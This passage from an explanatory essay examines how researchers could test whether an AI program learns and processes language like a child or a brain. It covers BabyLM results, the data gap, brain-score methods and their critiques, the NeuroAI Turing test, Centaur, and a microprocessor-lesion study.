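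Dupoux proposed a standard called cognitive indistinguishability, which a person and a machine meet on a given set of tests if their scores overlap. He wanted each test to measure what it claims to measure, give consistent results, and work with adults, children and machines. Researchers can ask an adult whether a sentence sounds odd, time how long a nine-month-old attends to different sounds, and read off the probability a program gives each sentence. Dupoux rejected Turing's imitation game, partly because very simple programs have fooled people in conversation.

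### A test the team could run

To turn the roadmap into an experiment, the team should first freeze the code so that nobody can adjust the learning algorithm after seeing the results. Dupoux recommends developing the program on some languages and testing it on others. Otherwise its programmers might build English word order into it without noticing.

The program then receives sound and video recorded from children's point of view, in the order the children experienced them. Fifty million words would be a reasonable limit, because *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing roughly that many words. The team saves copies of the program at points that match particular ages and gives each copy four kinds of test.

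| Measure | Procedure | What English-speaking children do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary growth | Play a word and ask which of four pictures it goes with, then count the words the program uses itself | Say a few words at twelve months and around 300 at two years |
| Grammatical judgement | Compare the probabilities the program gives to two sentences that differ in one point of grammar | Reach adult-like syntax by about five |
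| New-word inflection | Introduce an invented noun, such as "wug", and ask for two of them | Mostly say "wugs" by four or five, but struggle with some other endings |
| Typical errors | Count forms such as "goed" and "foots" in the program's speech | Make these errors for years, though only in a small share of cases |

The team should give an ordinary artificial network the same recordings and tests. If that network does as well as the recovered program, the result doesn't support the neuroscience that went into the program. The team could also scramble the parts it took from the brain, as Shiu and colleagues did with the fly's connections, and see whether the program learns less well.

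In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko introduced the "wug" test, which asks children for the plurals of invented words. A child who says "wugs" can't be repeating the plural from memory, because Berko made up the word. The children in her study, aged about four to seven, found other endings harder. Most of them could say "glasses", but only about a third turned the invented word "tass" into "tasses". A program that got every plural right would outperform these children, so it would resemble them less than a program that made the same mistakes.

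Errors such as "goed" are informative because adults don't make them, so children can't be copying. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) found that these errors make up only about 2.5 per cent of a typical child's irregular past tenses. Children often say "went" correctly for months before they first say "goed".

But a program can make the same errors for the wrong reason. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to form past tenses, and it too got worse at irregular verbs before it improved. Critics pointed out that Rumelhart and McClelland had started the network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then suddenly added 410 others, most of them regular. The relapse came from this schedule, which no child experiences. This is a good reason to take the order of the words from the recordings.

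A program's errors would be stronger evidence if they predicted something new about children. Simple programs for finding words tend to join words that often occur together, producing false words like "readit". In an experiment that Dupoux describes, eleven-month-olds preferred to listen to common false words over rare ones, and didn't distinguish the common ones from equally frequent real words.

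Nobody has recordings complete enough to run the full test. The Speechome project put cameras and microphones in every room of one child's home for three years and collected about 140,000 hours of audio, but the recordings don't show the world from the child's position. Families also have good reasons not to share such material. A program that learns from recordings also can't ask questions or get answers. Dupoux accepts this simplification and notes that it may make the task harder for the program than for a child.

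### The data gap in numbers

Current language models need far more text than any child hears. Dupoux estimates from four studies of families in different communities that adults speak between 8 million and 44 million words to a child by the age of four, though he warns that the conversions behind these figures are rough. The organisers of a competition described below set a limit of 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* equates with the first 13 years of life. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood.

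Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens make roughly three English words. The table uses that rate to convert the training data of two openly released models from tokens to words. The token counts come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 forum post.

| Learner | Words | Compared with the 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age four, group spoken to least | 8 million | 12 times smaller |
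| Child to age four, group spoken to most | 44 million | 2 times smaller |
| Child to about 13 | 100 million | the same |
| Person to adulthood | 200 million | 2 times larger |
| DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion tokens) | 11 trillion | 110,000 times larger |
| Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion tokens) | 30 trillion | 300,000 times larger |

A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years would need about 1.4 million years to hear all of DeepSeek-V3's training data.

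### What networks learn from a child's share

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth edition, adding a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Bazin and colleagues compared the winners of the first three editions.

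The most widely used test in the challenge, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair differs in one point of grammar, as in "The dogs near the gate are asleep" and "The dogs near the gate is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best model trained on 10 million words scores 81 per cent, and the best trained on 100 million scores 86 per cent. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and pooling the answers of 20 human judges raises this to 96 per cent. Bazin and colleagues think the pooled score may be the fairer comparison, because each judge saw only 335 pairs.

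Both top scores belong to GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 by combining two ways of training. GPT-type models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT-type models learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT-type models do better on BLiMP. One scored 80 per cent after training on 10 million words, while a GPT-2 model scored 75 per cent after 100 million. Later winners hid easy words less often during training. But children also have to produce sentences, which a model that only fills gaps is not built to do.

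The models do much worse on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from experience. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who moved the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct choice depends on how the sentence divides into phrases, not on word order. Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out rules of this kind and must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words performed barely above chance at forming questions. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children also failed to follow the phrase-based rule.

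Some results are more favourable. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that BERT-type models from the 2024 challenge had learned a diverse range of constructions. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first year's winners beat Llama 2, a model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, on the challenge's evaluation. Unlike Llama 2, the winners could not hold a conversation, so a high score on these tests does not amount to knowing a language.

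Making the training more like a child's experience has helped surprisingly little. Entrants who presented simple sentences first saw no consistent benefit. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in a new track combining images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

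Bazin and colleagues infer that these networks and children learn in different ways, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what a child hears. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, children in some communities hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk. Dupoux listed this resilience among the facts a good model should explain. The networks' failure on questions is better evidence of a difference, because most children learn to form them.

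The challenge is also easier than a child's task in several ways. Most models learn from written text, where the boundaries between words are already marked. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) counts only 39 per cent of the first year's data as the kind a child might plausibly encounter. A model may also go through its data repeatedly. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, which over 100 million words amounts to a billion words of practice. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not limit the amount of computing. The organisers originally defended repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories, but nobody knows how much language a child rehearses in this way.

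Training on a small amount of text helps a team test whether a recovered algorithm has the right built-in biases. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues, as a criticism, that a model trained on so little text mostly reflects the biases built into it by its architecture and training method. That is a drawback for measuring the statistics of English, but it is useful to a team studying those biases, which would learn much less about them from a model trained on trillions of words.

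### Learning words from one child's camera

Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, came closer to a child's actual input. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of one child's waking life, from a camera he wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video yielded around 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly by his parents.

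One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. The word "ball" could become linked to frames showing balls because the two often occurred together.

In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures taken from the child's own recordings. Across 22 kinds of thing, it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, while guessing would score 25 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the pairs of frames and utterances before training, the score fell almost to chance. A commercial-scale model trained on 400 million captioned images scored about 67 per cent, only slightly higher than the child's model. The child's model was right about 35 per cent of the time on plain photographs of objects from outside the recordings.

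This is good evidence that an ordinary network can learn some names for things from a small part of one child's experience, without any language-specific rules. But it covers little of the test set out above. The model received transcripts instead of sound, learned from still frames, and never had to produce language or judge a sentence. A two-year-old also knows far more than 22 words.

Larger collections have followed, including BabyView (Long and colleagues, 2024), which has 493 hours of video from children between 6 months and 5 years old. Models improved when trained on more of this video, but did worse than models trained on carefully selected images and text, especially at vision. In *BabyVLM* (2025), Wang and colleagues got better results by rewriting captions from existing image collections in simple, child-directed language than by training only on head-camera video. This is useful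 for engineers, but the rewritten captions are less realistic than the data Dupoux asked for.

### Is the data gap real?

According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Children learn words for things they have already seen and handled. By the age of 12 they have spent about 200 million waking seconds with their eyes open. The post assumes that each optic nerve has a million fibres carrying about 10 bits a second, and adds only 20 per cent for the second eye because both eyes see nearly the same scene:

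1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Forty trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. Measured this way, the child receives 15 times more data than the language model.

Byrnes replied that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight matters, even though he estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. These examples make it hard to explain how quickly children learn by how much they see. But they don't rule out that some physical experience is necessary, since even a deafblind child can touch and move things.

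Another explanation is that evolution has already done much of the learning. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a trained network and more likely supplies good settings and training signals, which is close to Marblestone's view. A modest head start can help. The forum post describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a network on 160 million tokens of wordless grid patterns generated by simple rules. It then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network trained from scratch, but that gain is far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap to be explained.

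The brain may also learn from less data because it is so large. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of language models and fitted a formula to their prediction error, or loss:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. A bigger network makes the second term smaller, which lets the third term grow without raising the loss, so the network can manage with less data. If developers have divided their computing budget in the best way between N and D, the second term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the third. An infinitely large network would have no second term at all, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its former size. The data could then shrink by a factor of

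1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. The same formula gives a greater saving, a factor of about 55, for a small network trained on an unusually large amount of text (8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens). If the formula holds, size alone therefore can't close the gap, though Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to one family of networks, all much smaller than a brain.

The post's other main proposal is that brains get more out of each experience by imagining what might follow from it. Programs that practise inside a learned model of a game need to play the real game much less. Byrnes accepts that this works as engineering but thinks it confuses the comparison with people. A program that plays 100 real games and 40 million imaginary ones has still needed 40 million games, whereas a person lost in thought is not taking in anything new.

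Some of the gap therefore comes from how the comparison is made, but nobody has shown that these corrections account for all of it. The post's guess is that closing the rest of the gap will take known methods and more computing, while Byrnes thinks the brain uses an algorithm not yet invented. The experiment with an ordinary network as the control would help settle this. If rich sensory experience explains most of children's speed, the ordinary network should learn nearly as fast as the recovered program when both receive the same recordings.

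### What a pass would prove

Language models already converse fluently, and their developers built them without reverse engineering a brain, so fluency can't show that a program uses the brain's algorithm. Learning from only as much language as a child gets is a more demanding test, but an engineer with no interest in neuroscience could still win the BabyLM challenge with a human-level score. That would show that a network can learn grammar from so little text without built-in grammatical rules, but not that children learn the same way.

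A program would be more convincing if it also made the errors children make, at the right ages and in several languages. Marr and Poggio similarly chose between two procedures for stereo vision by looking at how each one fails. But quite different learners may find the same things difficult, so even a close match in behaviour would be consistent with more than one algorithm.

Failure to learn language would be just as hard to interpret, because a program with no grammar might still be able to reason well. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men couldn't reliably distinguish "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion", but they could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, and understood that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers.

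These men had learned to talk and calculate long before their injuries, so their cases do not show that a mind could develop normally without language. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. They held jobs and handled money, but they couldn't reliably match the exact number of objects in a set larger than three. People may need language to acquire some abilities, even if they can keep those abilities after losing it.

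Other deaf Nicaraguans provide a harder test for the program. Few of them had much contact with one another until the late 1970s, when a school for special education opened in Managua. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children began to develop a common set of signs. Younger children who arrived later learned these signs and made them more systematic.

Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) asked successive groups of signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. The earliest signers usually showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Later signers more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. This split the event into parts they could reuse in other combinations, as speakers do with words.

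Byrnes claims in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that language models can't invent a language unless their training data already contains language. He offers no experiment, but simpler networks have developed their own codes when researchers rewarded them for communicating. Chaabouni, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) found that such networks used their longest messages for the most common things, the reverse of what human languages do.

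To run this test, the team would put several copies of the program in a shared world, remove all language from their input, and give them reasons to communicate. It would add untrained copies from time to time, since the Nicaraguan signs became more systematic as new children learned them. Success would be impressive because the program could not have copied the structure from anyone. Failure would mean less, since the deaf adults who used their own gestures had human brains but no one around them to share and develop a language with.

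An opaque program could pass all of these tests. Dupoux places his benchmark at Marr's computational level and would accept a system that bears little resemblance to a child's brain, provided it acquires the same knowledge of the language. He allows for adding tests of the brain's own processing later, but those would compare the program with the brain without requiring anyone to explain the program. A team that makes language learning its standard of success has therefore dropped the requirement that anyone understand the program. People apply the same standard to children when they accept that a five-year-old who says "wugs" has learned the rule for plurals, though nobody can say how the child's synapses store it.

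## Comparing the program with brain recordings and human behaviour

A program could learn language from about as many words as a child hears and still do it in a way no brain does. To check, the team can compare the program's internal activity with brain recordings from people given the same inputs. The usual measure is neural predictivity, also called a brain score, which is how well the program's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity on new inputs.

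### How the scoring works

Suppose volunteers read several hundred sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the researchers get one number per voxel for each sentence. They then feed the same sentences to the program and record the activity of its units.

No unit in the program stands for a particular voxel, so the team fits a linear map between the two. For each voxel, it looks for the weighted sum of unit activities that comes closest to the recordings:

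predicted response = b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₙuₙ

The u's are the activities of the program's units, and the b's are weights the team fits using, say, four fifths of the sentences. The team then uses the same b's to predict the responses to the remaining fifth, and calculates the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

The team has to test the map on sentences that weren't used to fit it, because a map this flexible can fit almost anything. It has one weight for each of the model's units, and a single layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 units. The larger of the two fMRI experiments in the best-known study of this kind used only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a map can usually reproduce the recordings it was fitted to even if the units' activity is random.

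Suppose the program predicts responses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to five new sentences, and the scanner records 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5. The correlation is 0.30, which looks poor. The sentence with the lowest prediction produced the second-strongest response.

But the recordings contain noise, which no model could predict. If a tenth of the variation in a voxel's recorded responses comes from the sentences and the rest is noise, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only √0.1, or about 0.32. This is the noise ceiling. The team divides the program's raw score by it:

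normalised score = 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 94 per cent

The program therefore scores 94 per cent although its predictions account for only 9 per cent of the variation in the recordings (0.30² = 0.09). With a score this high, a better model could predict these recordings only slightly more accurately. Better recordings might still reveal brain activity that the program misses, so the score does not mean that it predicts 94 per cent of what the brain is doing.

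The ceiling is also an estimate, based on how well recordings agree across repeats or across people. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.40, the same program would score 75 per cent.

### Language models and the brain's language areas

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, scored 43 language models in this way, using recordings from the parts of the brain that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. GPT2-XL did best overall. The table gives its normalised scores and the approximate raw correlations they imply.

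| Recordings | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL, normalised | Implied raw correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, people reading short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% | 0.32 | 10% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, people reading sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% | 0.17 | 3% |
| fMRI, people listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that networks with random weights scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer architecture is somewhat brain-like.

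If all this were right, engineers who knew little about the brain would have found part of its method by accident. A team with a recovered program would then have a simple way to show that it had done at least as well as those engineers.

### How much of the score comes from language?

Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring recordings resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the fitting set and the test set at random. If three sentences of a four-sentence passage are in the fitting set, a model that encodes only which passage a sentence comes from can predict the response to the fourth.

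In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT2-XL with a model that contains no information about language. This model gives each passage its own code and gives neighbouring sentences within the passage similar codes. When sentences were randomly assigned to training and test sets, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both fMRI reading experiments. It also accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other.

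The remedy is to hold out whole passages. The empty model then scores zero, because it has no useful code for a passage it has never seen, while GPT2-XL scores lower than before but still above zero. The layers of GPT2-XL that look most like the brain also change, from the early and late layers with random assignment to the middle layers with whole passages held out.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, then asked what the remaining predictions depend on. They built a baseline from the position of each word or sentence and the rate at which words appear. For the passages, they added GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same list whether it refers to money or a river. These simple features accounted for over 85 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 80 per cent in the sentences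 and nearly all of it in the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved the predictions for only about 3.4 per cent of voxels and 4.7 per cent of electrodes, and for none of the regions recorded during the stories.

Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights could carry this information. One step in its first layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so longer sentences produce larger totals when researchers add up the activity for all the words. The network also attaches a code to each position in the text, and even a random code makes the activity similar for sentences in the same position. So the untrained network's score is no reason to think that transformers are built like brains.

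When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the link between brain scores and next-word prediction also disappeared among models that take context into account. It remained only when they included models such as GloVe, which give each word a fixed vector and do poorly on both measures.

These results seriously weaken the 2021 conclusions, but the brain activity that position predicts might still reflect language processing. In the recordings of single sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Position may predict activity because it tracks that process. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether it does.

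### What survives the criticism

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed that assigning sentences at random had undermined the earlier results, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He checked other studies and found that most had held out continuous stretches of recording. He also noted that the three disputed datasets came from only five to ten people each, and that much of the material was isolated sentences or short passages. A larger study by Caucheteux and King had found the link with next-word prediction in about 100 people scanned with fMRI and 95 recorded with MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce.

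Hadidi and colleagues limited their published claims accordingly. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one with randomly assigned test items. They say that evidence from elsewhere is mixed but leans towards a link with next-word prediction.

Even if that link is real, the brain need not work by predicting words. Antonello and Huth (2024) offer another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. A network that learns to predict words may discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may use similar features without predicting anything. Similarly, a taxi driver and a postal worker would learn many of the same things about a city's streets, although their goals differ.

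A 2026 study of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found that transformers significantly predicted brain activity in all three languages. But the layers that predicted it best were not the ones expected from a theory based on word prediction, and a theory based on compressing information did no better. The study concludes that the similarity is robust but is weaker evidence of shared computation than researchers had assumed. Transformers and brains may simply represent word meanings in similar ways.

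There is also some evidence that the match has to do with language. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that correlations with brain activity are specific to models trained on human language, and that they persist when researchers reduce the number of features or use other measures of similarity. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained some language models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at ordinary language modelling. On more than 200 further tasks, these models did substantially worse than matched models not trained this way. Whatever the training removed was therefore useful for understanding language, though this doesn't show that the brain and the models use it in the same way.

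*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the most negative result. To pass, a model had to beat controls such as a copy of its own activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. It also had to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy in the expected places when Jia removed part of it, and come reasonably close to the reliability of the recordings. None of the 146 comparisons passed.

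A test that nothing passes may be too strict, so Jia also tried it on signals that ought to pass. In one dataset, activity from one recording session matched another session well enough to pass the test of similarity patterns. In another dataset, even one person's brain activity failed that test when Jia compared it with other people's. The language models also predicted badly from the start, with a positive raw correlation in only 35 of 414 cases. Other laboratories have had very different results, so Jia's result may reflect the particular data and processing as much as the language models.

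Given this dispute, a team with a recovered program should hold out whole stories, subtract what position and word rate can explain, and use an ordinary language model as a control, as in the language-learning test.

### As close as one brain is to another

No two brains are identical, so it would be unreasonable to require a perfect score when the program is compared with a particular person's brain. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Aran Nayebi explains in Middlebrooks (2025), *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, that when a model is an imperfect match, researchers have to find out whether the model is wrong or whether brains differ from one another by that much.

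Nayebi and his colleagues turned this into a standard. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should be as close to a brain as one brain is to another, both in its behaviour and in its internal activity. Researchers first choose a measure of similarity, M, and calculate two sets of scores:

brain to brain: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals i and j

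model to brain: M(X_model, Xᵢ) for every animal i

Here X is the activity recorded from an animal or model during the same series of inputs. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and its scores are not systematically worse.

To make the comparison fair, researchers have to correct for noise on both sides. A model gives the same response every time, but recordings from a second animal are as noisy as those from the first. Feather and colleagues use the correction

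corrected score = raw correlation / √(reliability of the predictions × reliability of the recordings)

where reliability is how well two halves of the data agree. Suppose the maze mouse's program predicts a real mouse's neurons with a raw correlation of 0.36, and a second mouse predicts them with only 0.30. The program seems to be the better match. But if the reliability of its predictions is 0.81 and that of the recordings is 0.49, its corrected score is 0.36/0.63, or 0.57. The second mouse's predictions come from noisy recordings and have a reliability of only 0.49, so its corrected score is 0.30/0.49, or 0.61. The second mouse is slightly closer after all, and the program is at 93 per cent of the standard.

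Most of the gap between 0.57 and 1 also exists between real mice. Without the second mouse for comparison, someone might think the program still had 43 per cent of the way to go.

No model has passed the test for a whole brain, since that would require human-like or animal-like behaviour as well as matching activity in every region. Some models come close for single regions. Feather and colleagues report that, in a region macaques use to recognise objects, models match an animal's brain activity about 90 per cent as well as another animal's does. The figure is almost 90 per cent in the mouse's visual cortex. Models also come close in a part of the rodent brain involved in navigation, but they still fall clearly short in a frontal region of the primate brain, in human hearing and in language.

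The conclusion about language does not necessarily contradict the near-perfect scores of 2021, because the two depend on different data, measures and ceilings. Any such score should be reported with its benchmark.

The test can also be too easy to pass. Three mice give three brain-to-brain scores and three model-to-brain scores. Even if every model score were worse than every brain-to-brain score, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20, which is not below the usual 5 per cent threshold. A statistical test on so few animals could hardly ever fail a model, so the second condition, about systematically worse scores, is necessary. Feather and colleagues accept that a pass may only show that the recordings were too limited to reveal the model's faults, and they recommend repeating the test with new inputs and measures.

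Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling et al. (2026) compared vision models with several brain regions at once. A visual area resembles its neighbours more than it resembles distant areas, so a good model of that area should show the same pattern of similarities. Models that scored equally well against a single region differed sharply on this test. Höfling et al. conclude that an ordinary brain score may be enough to show that a model is a useful tool, but that claiming it uses the brain's algorithm requires stronger evidence.

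The choice of inputs causes some of the problem. Representational similarity analysis, a common alternative to the linear map, measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Suppose every picture of an aeroplane has a blue background and every picture of a tractor has a green one. A system that sorts by shape and a system that sorts by colour would then group the pictures in the same way. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows by simulation that such coincidences can produce high similarity scores for systems that classify objects in quite different ways. Experimenters can tell the shape and colour systems apart by showing aeroplanes on green backgrounds.

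### Predicting people's choices

A program that works as people do should also make the choices people make, including the bad ones. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to predict these choices. They started with Llama 3.1, an openly released language model with 70 billion weights, and trained a small number of additional weights to predict the choices in a collection called Psych-101. The collection contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In a gambling task, for example, the text describes two slot machines, then lists which one the person chose each time and how many points they won.

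Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of the training. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e⁻⁰·⁴⁴), compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in almost every experiment.

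Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a task's story, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine to a task that had two. Its internal activity predicted fMRI recordings better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data.

Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. They also got it to report reaction times of one millisecond, which is physically impossible for a person. Psychologists design such tests to reveal the limits of human memory and speed, and a model without those limits probably doesn't produce its answers the way people do.

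Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always choose the same option. Centaur often still made the choices people had made in the original task. One likely reason is that a person's earlier choices predict the next one well. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times running will probably press it again, and a model can learn this pattern without any information about what the buttons do. It can then predict the person's choices well without explaining why they preferred the left button.

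More data of the same kind may not settle such questions. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted each of 20 models of vision to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers then used each model to generate artificial judgements, and fitted all 20 models to these to see whether they could identify the one responsible, but the model that fitted best was sometimes not the one that had generated the judgements.

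Centaur's makers used it to find an explanation that people can read. They started with a simple model of how people choose between two products using experts' ratings. With Centaur, they identified choices that were predictable but that the simple model got wrong, and they used these cases to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The simple model is the explanation, since nobody can yet say how Centaur arrives at its predictions. But without Centaur, the researchers would not have known whether the simple model's mistakes came from randomness in people's choices or from something they had overlooked.

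### Control without an explanation

In the Quanta Magazine interview *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*, Schrimpf describes his approach as collecting more data and building "models where we might not actually understand the internal mechanisms". He calls this a bet that such models will prove more useful than the classical approach, and he thinks most people underestimate how good they already are.

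His best example is an experiment he published with Greta Tuckute and others in 2024. They recorded people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences and fitted a linear map from a GPT model's activity to the strength of the response in their language areas. They then used the map to find new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses. When new volunteers read these sentences in the scanner, their language areas responded as predicted.

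This is a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary sentences, because the researchers deliberately looked for extreme cases, where a model that relied on coincidences in the original 1,000 sentences would probably fail. The test also showed that the language areas respond most strongly to sentences that are somewhat surprising or odd in form, and weakly to very predictable ones, a finding that anyone can understand.

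Quanta Magazine reports that Schrimpf hopes to use such models to design a typeface that people with dyslexia find easier to read, or to plan treatment for depression. He says researchers are still far from influencing activity related to decision-making or general memory. He also worries that the technology is moving faster than the law.

Feather and colleagues go further and claim that a model which reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it, but this is true only for some kinds of control. A barometer predicts storms, but nobody can prevent a storm by moving the needle. The sentence experiment worked because the researchers changed the input, which the model also receives. If doctors want to stimulate neurons directly, they need a model whose internal parts respond to interference as the brain's parts do, and a high brain score does not guarantee this.

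The distinction matters for a recovered program because its builders claim to have copied how the brain works. Nayebi gives the example of the retina, whose main cell types biologists know. Someone could train a transformer on recordings of the retina's output and predict new output very well without checking whether anything inside the transformer corresponds to those cells. To support a claim about mechanism, a team could alter the same cells in its program and in a living retina and compare the effects, as Shiu and colleagues did with the fly. It can do this only if it knows which part of the program corresponds to which cells.

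## Trying to read a program that works

To say what each part of its program does, a team has to read what the program has learned. If the team starts with the whole program, it has no known answer to check its conclusions against. Researchers have therefore tried their methods on systems that are much smaller or already understood.

### A chip that people already understand

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and an Atari games console used an almost identical chip. A group of enthusiasts removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. Their wiring diagram is so accurate that a simulation based on it can run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated this simulation as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every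 transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which nobody can do with the neurons of a mouse.

Engineers explain the chip in terms of larger parts. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as an order to add the numbers in two small stores called registers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits, and an arithmetic unit adds the numbers. This unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this account.

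In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two digits, and one game may need a job that another doesn't, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might.

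Other standard methods also found patterns that looked meaningful:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples studied have no direct role in setting brightness |
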